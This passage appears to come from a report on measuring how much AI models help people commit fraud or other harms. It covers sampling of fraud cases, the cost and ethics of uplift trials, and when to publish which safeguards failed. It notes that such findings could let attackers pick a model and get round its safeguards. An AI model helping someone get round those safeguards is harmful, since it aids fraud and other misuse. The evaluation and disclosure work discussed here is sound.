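A small random sample would be even better than many voluntary reports. If investigators thoroughly examined 200 randomly chosen fraud cases and found that the fraudster had used a model in 100, the 95 per cent interval for the share would be about 43 to 57 per cent. In the fraud example, the range of forecasts due to uncertainty about that input would narrow from 11,200–14,800 to about 12,600–13,400. The sample would still miss fraudsters whom the police never identify, who may use AI more or less than the others.

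### Cost, ethics and the risk of publishing a guide

Large trials are expensive. At the laboratory trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, the 1,600 people needed to detect a rise from 7 to 11 per cent would cost about $20 million. That could be reasonable for a danger that might kill millions, but not for every type of fraud. Two more minutes of paperwork on each of the million complaints the FBI receives in a year would take more than 33,000 hours, which is another reason to prefer a random sample.

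Trials raise ethical problems partly because a good one teaches people something. Active Site trained participants in safety and obtained approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, but the participants still gained laboratory experience that someone could misuse. Gupta and colleagues avoided physical work, so they had to rely on experts' opinions of whether a plan would succeed. A phishing trial has a different problem, because employees can't behave naturally if they have just agreed to receive a fake email. Organisations can instead warn staff in general terms that tests happen, and researchers can avoid recording which individuals fell for one.

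Deciding what to publish is the hardest problem. If researchers report which model helps most, with which step, and which safeguards failed, attackers can use that information to choose a model and get around its safeguards. Leaving all of it out would prevent anyone else from checking the work, and METR argues that policymakers need transparent methods to interpret a trial correctly. Researchers could publish the success rates, the uncertainty intervals and the rules they set in advance, and let independent reviewers with security clearance see the transcripts and materials.

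Evaluators can also delay publishing a weakness until it has been fixed. Gupta and colleagues report that after finding uplift in the radiological domain, Amazon added protections and retested the model before its wider release, and it no longer crossed the threshold. Outsiders read about the weakness only after it had been fixed. With an open-weight model, developers have to do the testing and repairs before release.
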